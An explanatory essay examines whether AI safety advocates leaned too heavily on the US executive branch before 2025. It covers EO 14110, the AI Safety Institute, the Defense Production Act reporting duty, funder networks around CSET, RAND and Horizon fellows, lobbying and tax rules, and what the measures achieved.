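# Whether AI safety advocates relied too heavily on the US executive branch before 2025

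## What were the executive-branch channels, and what is the dispute about them?

AI safety advocates are people and organisations working to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, including think tanks, funders, lobby groups and sympathetic officials. Between 2021 and January 2025, they gained much of their influence over US federal policy through the executive branch (the White House and the agencies that answer to the president). That route led to voluntary promises from leading AI companies, an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 (EO 14110), and the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a testing body created in November 2023. Congress had written none of this into law. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Critics had already begun to ask whether advocates had relied too heavily on one branch of government.

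Much of the argument is about durability, or how long a measure keeps having an effect after the people who made it leave office. This depends a good deal on the measure's legal form.

### Four ways to act, and how each is undone

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide from Congress's research service, notes that no statute gives the president a general power to issue one. An order has legal force only where it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power Congress has delegated. The White House budget office, the interested agencies and the Justice Department's lawyers usually review drafts. But President Kennedy set this procedure by executive order, and presidents have skipped it without legal consequence. An order can therefore be issued within months, or within days if the president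 is in a hurry.

An executive order does not lapse when the president who signed it leaves office, but a later president can revoke it just as quickly, by signing another. Wilhelm, also of the research service, quotes an adviser to George W. Bush who described one order as something "future presidents have to repeal or live with". Congress can cancel an order that rests on delegated power, or codify it by putting its content into a statute. An order can also fail before anyone signs it. In May 2026 the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony for an AI order, but a few last-minute calls stopped the order, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) in *AI Governance by Phone Call*.

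An agency rule, or regulation, can legally bind private companies if Congress has given the agency power to make it. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect (Bowers and Sheffner, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, 2021). To repeal the rule, a later administration must generally repeat these steps (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021; Harvard EELP, *Regulatory Process Summary*, 2025). It must also give good reasons for the change and consider the people who relied on the old rule, and courts can check that it did.

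This protection covers only finished rules. New administrations typically tell agencies to stop work on pending rules and withdraw final ones not yet published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Congress can also overturn a rule through ordinary legislation or a fast-track procedure.

A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. Congress has no deadline for passing one, and most bills never become law. Only another law can repeal a statute. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, an AI statute in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, dates from 1 January 2021. Congress also controls federal spending, so even executive action on AI depended on it for funding. EO 14110 told the Energy Department to build AI testing tools within "available appropriations", and a week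 after the signing, Roll Call's *Dueling interests ask if Biden goes too far on AI* (2023) reported that funding for the order's work remained unresolved.

Voluntary agreements need no legal authority. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments on safety, security and transparency, which are summarised in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). A company can abandon such a promise if it is willing to accept the embarrassment. The commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Vinson & Elkins' *Biden Enlists Tech Titans in AI Safety Push* records Biden saying that managing the risks would take new laws.

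### NIST and the Defense Production Act

The executive branch dealt with frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, mostly through two existing channels. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory and standards agency inside the Commerce Department. By NIST's account, Congress founded it in 1901 because American measurement lagged behind Britain's and Germany's. It now works on everything from atomic clocks to computer chips. NIST publishes standards that others choose to adopt, and *NIST*, a profile by the engineers' association IEEE, describes the agency as non-regulatory. The agency's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, was also voluntary.

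That made NIST a natural but weak home for AISI. The agency had technical credibility and was not in conflict with industry, but it could not compel a company to hand over a model. NIST was established by statute but AISI was not, so a commerce secretary could rename or redirect the institute without asking Congress.

The White House turned to the Defense Production Act to compel companies to act. President Truman signed it in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could make private industry produce what national defence required. According to Mehra's Mercatus Center brief *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), its main parts let the president put defence orders ahead of a firm's other contracts, expand production through loans and subsidies, and use a range of other powers. Trump and Biden both used it during the COVID-19 pandemic, for ventilators and vaccines among other things.

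EO 14110 relied on a less familiar provision, which lets the president obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Section 4.2 of the order, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *EO 14110* (2024), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to impose reporting duties on companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to. These are large, general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report

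- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected them against attack;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs in order to run it) and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report very large computing clusters.

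On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. The bureau did not publish a proposed rule that would have required quarterly reports until 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The comment period ended on 11 October, a little over three months before a new president took office. The White House claimed in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that it had made developers disclose safety test results, but the continuing duty to report had not become a final rule, which would have been slow to undo.

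The legal basis for the reporting duty was also disputed. Mehra argues that the Act exists to secure the production and supply of tangible goods, and that Biden stretched it by using it mainly to collect information about AI. The brief concedes that the information provision gave the duty a plausible basis. The bureau answered that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI models, so the government needs to know how reliable and secure those models are. Either way, the power came from the Act, so revoking Biden's order removed the instruction to use it but left the power in place.

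### From 2021 to January 2025

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law less than three weeks before Biden took office in January 2021. In October 2022 the White House published a non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the release of ChatGPT soon afterwards brought AI to wide political attention. NIST's framework followed in January 2023, the company commitments in July, EO 14110 on 30 October and AISI in November. Agencies spent 2024 carrying out the order, and in late July the White House announced that they had met every deadline so far. Trump, who had promised during the campaign to rescind the order, won the election in November and rescinded it on 20 January 2025 (Frazier, 2025, *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*). Two months later the US still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI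 Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025).

### The charge

Critics say that advocates put too much effort into measures that one election could undo. The order, the institute and the White House's influence over the companies all depended on the same people staying in office, so a change of administration would put all three at risk at once.

Analysts saw this before the order was revoked. In January 2024, a year before the revocation, Turner Lee and Malamud (2024) warned in *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that without Congress the order's guidelines might prove "toothless and transitory". In December 2024, after Trump's election but before he took office, Leicht (2024) judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety advocates had failed to protect their achievement from hostile politics.

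A commenter on Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), an essay by the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, points out that under the executive order a company could have reported alarming test results and then released the model anyway. On this view, the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly unless further measures followed, and those measures needed support from both parties. The commenter argues that pushing for an executive order, which is by definition not bipartisan, made those measures harder to pass.

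However, critics disagree about what the mistake was. Leicht counts the safety institutes, including AISI, as the main success of the period, and faults advocates for pressing early for binding regulation rather than putting more effort into funding and codifying those institutes. This criticism is compatible with thinking the executive branch was the right place to start.

### The defence

Defenders answer that the executive was the only part of the federal government able to act in time. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Biden's chief of staff, who said the president had told his staff that they could not move at a normal government pace. Congress was still in the early stages of its own debate when Biden signed the order, which set agencies deadlines of between 90 days and a year. The Insurance Journal (2024) reported that, three months later, nine agencies had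 submitted risk assessments to the Department of Homeland Security, while efforts to pass AI legislation had stalled despite numerous high-level forums.

That difference in speed was nearly decisive for anyone who expected dangerous capabilities within a few years. Even a single compulsory survey of AI developers is more useful than a better law that never passes. Another participant in the discussion under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* adds that reporting can have an effect without any follow-up, because a company that must disclose bad results has a strong reason to reduce them.

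Supporters also saw these steps as only a beginning. When the companies made their commitments in July 2023, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, called them valuable but said in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they must lead to binding regulations. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) suggested that a Trump administration would find the order much harder to repeal once agencies had finished most of its tasks. This was wrong about the order itself, since repeal took one signature. It may have been closer to right about the finished work, because revoking an order does not withdraw published standards or erase what officials have learned about testing models.

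### Three separate questions

People who argue about this often switch between asking whether things turned out badly, whether advocates chose badly, and whether advocates could have done better, even though these questions can have different answers.

Whether things turned out badly depends on what disappeared, what survived and what has come back, and that balance has changed since January 2025. AISI still exists as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in May 2026 it announced partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some models before release. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) attributes the administration's shift largely to alarm over what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks. The partial return therefore makes the outcome look less bad, but it doesn't show that the earlier strategy caused the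 return. Executive orders also remain in use. Trump signed one on AI on 2 June 2026, though NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) stresses that it rules out mandatory licensing.

Whether advocates chose badly depends on what they knew in 2023 and 2024, so the order's revocation does not by itself show that they did. They knew that a successor could undo the order, but not who would win in November 2024, and they disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous. Even Leicht concedes that the case for holding back is weaker if capabilities jump suddenly, with no smaller disasters to serve as warnings.

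Judging whether advocates could have done better requires naming an alternative and estimating its chances. EO 14110 was in force for just under fifteen months. Suppose that a statute with the same content would have lasted ten years. Counting only months in force, a one-in-eight chance of passing that statute would have been worth about as much as the certainty of the order. The statute's figures are invented, and changing them can change the answer a lot. Readers who think the next two years matter most will favour the order, while those who think Congress had a real chance of acting will favour the bill. The comparison also assumes that advocates had to choose one route, but an organisation with enough staff could have pursued both. Criticism of such an organisation has to be about how it divided its effort.

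## How much of the effort went to the executive branch?

AI safety advocates kept no shared records, so nobody can say exactly how they divided their work between the White House and Congress. The available evidence, which consists of job histories, grants, lobbying disclosures and one head count, confirms a close link to the Biden White House. But the funder behind that link also paid for staff in Congress, and it spent far more on research than safety groups reported spending on lobbying.

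### From Georgetown to the White House

Open Philanthropy, a funder that appears throughout this history, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025. One of its major early grantees in Washington was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, according to Politico's October 2023 report *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Those grants made up almost all of CSET's funding.

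CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, overseeing policy on technology and national security. While there, he hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help shape the administration's AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) bases this account on government papers released under the Freedom of Information Act.

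Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks for hard-to-fill jobs. The specialist usually stays on the home institution's payroll, so an outside body can end up paying for someone who works inside the government. In Buchanan's case, however, the government reimbursed Georgetown for salary and benefits at the end of each month, which weakens any suggestion that a donor was paying for a White House adviser. The donor had still provided nearly all the funding for the think tank that Buchanan came from.

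Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Trump had used the same Act to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, so shared funding is poor evidence that anyone was taking instructions.

This kind of arrangement was not unique to AI safety. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, indirectly paid the salaries of several people in the White House science office. *Scoop* (Axios, 2024) reports that tech executives helped fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration through the 1970 Act.

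### RAND and the drafting of EO 14110

After leaving the White House, Matheny became chief executive of RAND, a large research organisation that has long advised the US government. Open Philanthropy then gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed EO 14110. A further $2.5 million went to technology policy training and research, and in announcing it Open Philanthropy praised Matheny's earlier work, including his time in the White House. The four gifts total $28.5 million, all of which Matheny could spend at his discretion.

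RAND helped write the order, but accounts differ on how much. Most of the public evidence appears in a 2024 letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz was attacking the order and the network around it. According to his letter, Matheny acknowledged RAND's help a few days before the signing. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff, including its senior information scientist, had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4.

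These accounts differ less than they seem to, because even a complete draft from an outside body is only a recommendation, and White House officials decide what to keep. The section is the more important detail, since Section 4 contained both the reporting duty and the instructions to NIST on testing. Even if RAND influenced only that section, it was working on the part of the order that mattered most to people worried about catastrophic risk.

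Cruz's letter also argues that the order contains all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the hearing took place less than six weeks before the signing, when such a long order must already have been well advanced. The testimony could just as easily have followed the draft.

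There are other reasons not to treat EO 14110 as the network's own product. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who led the work on it, was a veteran Democratic policy adviser from outside the network who had served in Bill Clinton's White House. The order also covered much more than frontier models, including civil rights, privacy and the effects of AI on workers. Matheny had left the White House 16 months before Biden signed it. Many other people were also involved in the administration's AI work. Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet, reviewed the later careers of 35 former Biden staff who had been involved in AI policy.

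Advocates did have influence in the White House, including over the provisions they cared about most. That influence ran through a few well-placed people, which made it both effective and inexpensive, so we can infer little from it about where most of the money and staff went.

### The same network in Congress

In October 2023, Politico tried to show how far Open Philanthropy's influence extended, and much of what it found was in Congress. Its report was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical backgrounds and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks for a year or two. Open Philanthropy started the programme and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022.

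Politico named the hosts of a number of past and present Horizon fellows:

- in Congress, the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Richard Blumenthal, as well as the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee;
- in the executive branch, the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State;
- outside government, RAND and CSET, among other think tanks.

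The list has six congressional hosts and three executive ones. A reporter selected them, and a reporter interested in forthcoming AI bills would naturally focus on Congress, so the two-to-one ratio is not a reliable measure of the real distribution. The list does show that the network did not ignore Congress. Heinrich, Rounds and Young were the three senators working most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation, while Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, were drawing up a plan to license advanced AI.

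It is less clear how much the fellows did there. At least two of them attended Schumer's closed AI forum in September 2023, and Open Philanthropy said on a web page that fellows would help with "drafting legislation". But Young's spokesperson said the senator's fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked mostly on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, and later got a permanent job with the committee.

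Ethics specialists objected to the whole arrangement. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has policy interests, and saw a conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not select people for their views on AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. In an August 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

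Horizon's fellows and host organisations agree on placements between themselves, and Horizon pays only after they have agreed, as Zwetsloot explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). A fellow can also spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or an agency. Where fellows work therefore reflects which offices wanted help and what the fellows preferred, at least as much as any plan to favour one branch.

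A later recruitment notice from the Horizon Institute for Public Service gives a total of more than 80 full-time placements since 2022, with 35 more fellows due in 2026, but does not separate executive branch placements from those in Congress and think tanks. Its 2024 call for applicants, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, lists the White House and the Commerce Department among past hosts, alongside Senate committees and House offices. The programme was also modest in size. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's four gifts to RAND combined.

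Some of the people with the closest links to the White House were also making their case to Congress in person. Alstott, for example, had worked with Matheny in the White House. On 19 April 2023, six months before EO 14110, he emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by eBay's creator. He said he had already shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final.

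Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, and CSET's executive director testified to the Senate alongside Alstott that September. Republican Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". In an April 2024 paper on AI and misinformation, which Cruz's letter quotes, RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the executive order and urged Congress to consider something more permanent.

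None of this produced a licensing law, but it shows that the people who helped with the executive order had not given up on legislation. Alstott had taken a proposal to Congress well before the order appeared.

### Lobbying, and why charities do so little of it

A few safety groups lobbied Congress openly. Jason Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy drafted its own legislation and employed in-house lobbyists, one of whom had more than 16 years' experience in the House. Its lobbying disclosures total $483,720 from December 2023 to early 2025, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* links the group's filings to the AI Labeling Act of 2023, a Senate bill from Democrat Brian Schatz.

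The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also had a lobbyist, Varun Krovi. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Krovi described the value of teaching members of Congress and their staff about the technology without asking them to support or oppose a particular bill. Safety groups also later joined a campaign to write AISI into law.

AI safety advocates ran small operations by Washington standards. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, although that covered all their lobbying, not just AI. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 2,136 people who lobbied on AI in 2023.

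The sums were also small compared with what went to research. Open Philanthropy's two large grants to CSET were worth about 200 times the Center for AI Policy's total reported lobbying spending. The comparison is rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The CSET money covered several years and many subjects besides catastrophic risk, while lobbying disclosures leave out general education and can include contact with senior executive officials.

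Tax law explains some of the attention to the executive branch. Most think tanks and many advocacy groups are 501(c)(3) charities, whose donors can deduct their gifts. These charities can lose their tax exemption if attempts to influence legislation become a substantial part of their activities. The IRS counts bills in Congress and state legislatures as legislation, but not actions by executive and administrative bodies.

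Suppose a charity wants AI companies to report dangerous test results. Asking a senator to vote for a bill requiring this uses up part of the charity's limited lobbying allowance, but asking the White House to put the same requirement in an executive order does not. The Alliance for Justice, which advises non-profits on these rules, says that charities that measure their lobbying by how much they spend can seek to influence executive orders, regulations and agency policies without using any of this allowance.

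The law therefore makes it easier for a charity to work with the executive branch than to lobby Congress, and easier still to do research. Charities may still do some lobbying, and they can brief congressional staff on the risks of AI without taking a position on a bill. Advocates who want to lobby more can form a separate non-profit, but its donors get no tax deduction. We can only guess how much these rules changed anyone's plans, but they would have favoured work with the executive branch even if every funder had thought Congress was the better target.

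### Three researchers for every advocate

In 2025 Green-Lowe tried to measure how organisations working on AI governance in the United States divided their staff between research and advocacy. He sorted staff by job title, using the organisations' websites and some help from LinkedIn. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He split managers' time between the two groups where necessary, and divided support staff according to how much research and advocacy their organisation did.

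This gave the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe was confident that the true ratio was between three and four. He thought the balance was backwards because AI policy research helps only if somebody takes the results to people with power, and a small group of advocates cannot do that for a much larger group of researchers.

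Green-Lowe's ratio of researchers to advocates depends partly on whom he counted. He left out the ten staff of his own organisation, which was running out of money, and the 22 at Epoch AI, which mostly studies trends in AI capabilities. Counting his organisation's staff as advocates lowers the ratio to about 3.1, and also counting Epoch's staff as researchers raises it to 3.4. He also tested a case in which every researcher spent a tenth of the working week on advocacy, half as effectively as a professional, and still got nearly three to one.

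The direction of the result is therefore fairly secure, even though Green-Lowe did not publish the list of names. He also had an obvious interest in the conclusion, because he had been unable to persuade most of the field's large funders to support his group, which later closed. A bigger problem is that job titles are a poor guide to what people in Washington do. Alstott was an information scientist at a research organisation, but he took a licensing plan to dozens of congressional staff.

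The count does not separate advocates who focused on Congress from those who focused on the executive branch, so its ratio cannot prove that the field neglected Congress. It also describes 2025, after the order was revoked, rather than the years when advocates were choosing their strategy. And it excludes government employees, so it would miss someone like Buchanan.

A later essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, still repeats the figure in arguing that the field rewards research over advocacy. The essay estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. That is a guess, but if it is even roughly right, advocates were neglecting officials in both branches.

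### Which imbalance was it?

The imbalance with the strongest evidence is between research and advocacy. It appears in the grants, the lobbying disclosures and Green-Lowe's count, and each source has different weaknesses.

The case that advocates put more effort into the executive branch than into Congress is weaker. They had fellows, witnesses and lobbyists in Congress, and the known placements do not show that they put more people into the executive branch. But their people in the White House were more senior. A presidential adviser can help to turn a proposal into policy, while a fellow in a senator's office can at best help to write a bill that needs majorities in both chambers. Buchanan alone may have had as much influence as a dozen fellows, which a head count does not capture.

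Judging the strategy by its achievements can also exaggerate how much effort went to the executive branch. Advocates won an order and an institute from the executive branch but no comparable statute from Congress, partly because Congress failed to act on what they brought to it. The staffing figures also suggest that most of the people available for a bigger campaign in Congress were in research organisations, and that abandoning the White House would have freed few.

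The party imbalance differed by branch. Anyone who worked with the White House between 2021 and January 2025 was working with a Democratic administration. In Congress, the same network reached Democrats and Republicans. Two of the four senators whose fellows Politico identified were Republicans, and Alstott's plan went to staff from both parties. But Moskovitz, the network's main donor, had pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump in the 2016 election.

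Money aimed specifically at Republicans came later. In July 2026, Public First Action, an AI safety group, announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That sum is about 30 times what the Center for AI Policy reported spending on lobbying from late 2023 to early 2025.

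## What did the executive route deliver before 2025?

By 20 January 2025 the executive route had produced export controls on AI chips, promises from sixteen companies, a reporting requirement, a government testing body and a national security memorandum. Officials knew much more about frontier models as a result, but none of these measures let them stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model.

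| Date | Measure | Legal force | Result by 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chip export controls | Binding on exporters | In force, with several extensions |
| July 2023 | Company commitments | None | Sixteen companies signed up |
| October 2023 | EO 14110 | Binding on agencies, which could compel reports from developers | Over 100 tasks complete, by the White House's count |
| November 2023 | AISI | No power over companies | Draft guidance and a consortium of about 280 members |
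| August 2024 | AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary | Tests of two models before release |
| October 2024 | National security memorandum | Binding on agencies | Some deadlines still to come |

### Chip controls and company promises

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Exporters needed a licence, which the bureau would usually refuse. The official aim was to slow China's military modernisation. The rule took effect in stages within two weeks, because export-control law lets the bureau skip the usual public comments. A later administration can rewrite such a rule just as quickly, so it is less protected than most final regulations. The bureau's power to issue these rules is more secure, because it comes from a statute that Trump signed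 in 2018.

It is hard to say how much credit AI safety advocates deserve for the controls. CSET had published research on China's dependence on foreign chipmaking tools, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, had left the White House only four months before the rule. But many officials with no particular interest in catastrophic AI risk also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, and the first Trump administration had already used export rules against the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC. The controls made it harder for Chinese developers to train frontier models, but did not restrict how American developers trained or tested theirs.

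The July 2023 commitments targeted those American developers. Companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights and develop watermarks for AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported on nine months of work under EO 14110.

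The White House created no body to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Courtney Radsch, one of several scholars who assessed the administration's record for Brookings (2024), concluded that voluntary commitments had proved insufficient. But by making them, the largest developers publicly accepted that outsiders should test a model before its release.

### How the reporting duty worked

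The reporting duty in section 4.2 of EO 14110 was the first federal requirement aimed at the training of frontier models. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as an addition), or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. Biological models are usually much smaller, and the government worried that one might help someone design a pathogen.

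The order also required owners to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity, so they would take several weeks. Officials could see from these reports where a company could train a reportable model, even if it had not announced plans to train one.

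Developers had to describe their training plans, their security measures and the results of their red-team tests. Until NIST produced guidance on testing, the order required them to report any tests they had run on four dangers:

- whether the model made it easier for people outside governments to develop or use biological weapons;
- whether it could find software vulnerabilities and write programs to exploit them;
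- whether people could use it to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could copy or spread itself.

Companies also had to report what they had done to reduce these dangers. But in this first phase, they had to hand over only the results of tests they had chosen to run.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the first round of reporting at a Stanford event on 26 January 2024, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). That round was a single compulsory survey. The rule proposed in September 2024 would have made reporting quarterly. A company would email the bureau about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's detailed questions and 14 days to correct any incomplete answer. A company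 with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The burden was small. The bureau estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about two months of one person's work each.

### What the government could do with a report

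The Bureau of Industry and Security listed several national defence uses for the information. Officials could judge whether a model was reliable and secure enough for military equipment, and whether the government should encourage companies to develop particular kinds of model. They could also learn about dangerous capabilities early enough to invest in defences, or find out that a company needed better protection against theft. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) likewise presented the rule as a way to assess capabilities relevant to defence.

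Neither the order nor the proposed rule let officials delay a training run or block a release. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who deliberately refuses to provide required information faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000. A company could therefore be punished for hiding a dangerous test result, but not for releasing the model after reporting it.

### Did any model cross the thresholds?

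No general-purpose model released while the order was in force is known to have exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold. In September 2024 the bureau wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that Grok-3 was the first model above it. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, about a month after Trump revoked the order.

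Companies still sent in reports, because the duty also covered plans to train powerful models and large computing clusters. By October 2024, according to the White House, developers had told the Commerce Department about both, as well as their red-team results. A model as large as Grok-3 takes months to plan and train, so xAI's preparations almost certainly fell under the duty. The department did not name the companies that had to report, and it did not publish anything they sent, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the information was.

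The duty would soon have covered many more models. By September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited an estimate that training Grok 4 took about five times as much computation as the threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The commerce secretary could have raised the threshold as that number grew.

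Biological models had already crossed their lower threshold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified a protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, trained with about six times that much compute. However, researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap had finished training it four months before Biden signed the order, and American reporting rules would not normally have applied to them. The American protein model ESM3, released in June 2024, is a better test. Its developers report in Biohub's *ESM3* that training took more than 10²⁴ operations, at least ten times the threshold.

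Even then, the quarterly rule proposed three months later left biological models to a separate survey. The threshold also left a gap because it covered only models trained mainly on biological data. Meta's language model Galactica was trained with more than 10²³ operations, and its training data included protein and gene databases, but most of that data was not biological. Epoch AI calculated that a general model could use 10²⁵ operations and train on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences, and still be covered by neither threshold.

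### How much of the order did agencies carry out?

Researchers at Stanford University divided EO 14110 into 150 requirements, checked them against public evidence, and could confirm less progress than the White House reported. In January 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every task due within 90 days. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) could confirm that agencies had fully implemented 11 of the 21 requirements due by then. Another eight were in progress, and there was no clear evidence for the other two. At 180 days, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* confirmed 49 of 69.

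The researchers used only public evidence, and some of the work was confidential, so the gap does not mean that the White House invented its results. They rated the reporting duty as "in progress" partly because the Commerce Department had not disclosed how it was dealing with companies. In other cases there was no obvious reason for secrecy. For instance, the White House announced that the Transportation Department had set up a working group on AI, but the researchers found no specific information about it elsewhere.

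At the order's first anniversary, the White House said that agencies had completed more than 100 tasks, all on time. Radsch credited agencies with completing all 150, but the White House had counted only the tasks due in the first year. The total is a poor measure of the order's effect on catastrophic risk, because it counts a report the same as a binding requirement. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024) listed achievements that included a report from the attorney general on AI in criminal justice and Labor Department guidance on discrimination in hiring.

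A few of the completed tasks concerned catastrophic risk. The Energy Department built tools for evaluating AI models and used them to test for risks to nuclear security. The White House science office wrote a framework asking makers of custom DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences and to screen their customers. From 2025, anyone receiving federal research money would have to buy such DNA from companies that followed the framework. The government could enforce this through its grants, without a new law. Agencies also hired more than 250 AI specialists.

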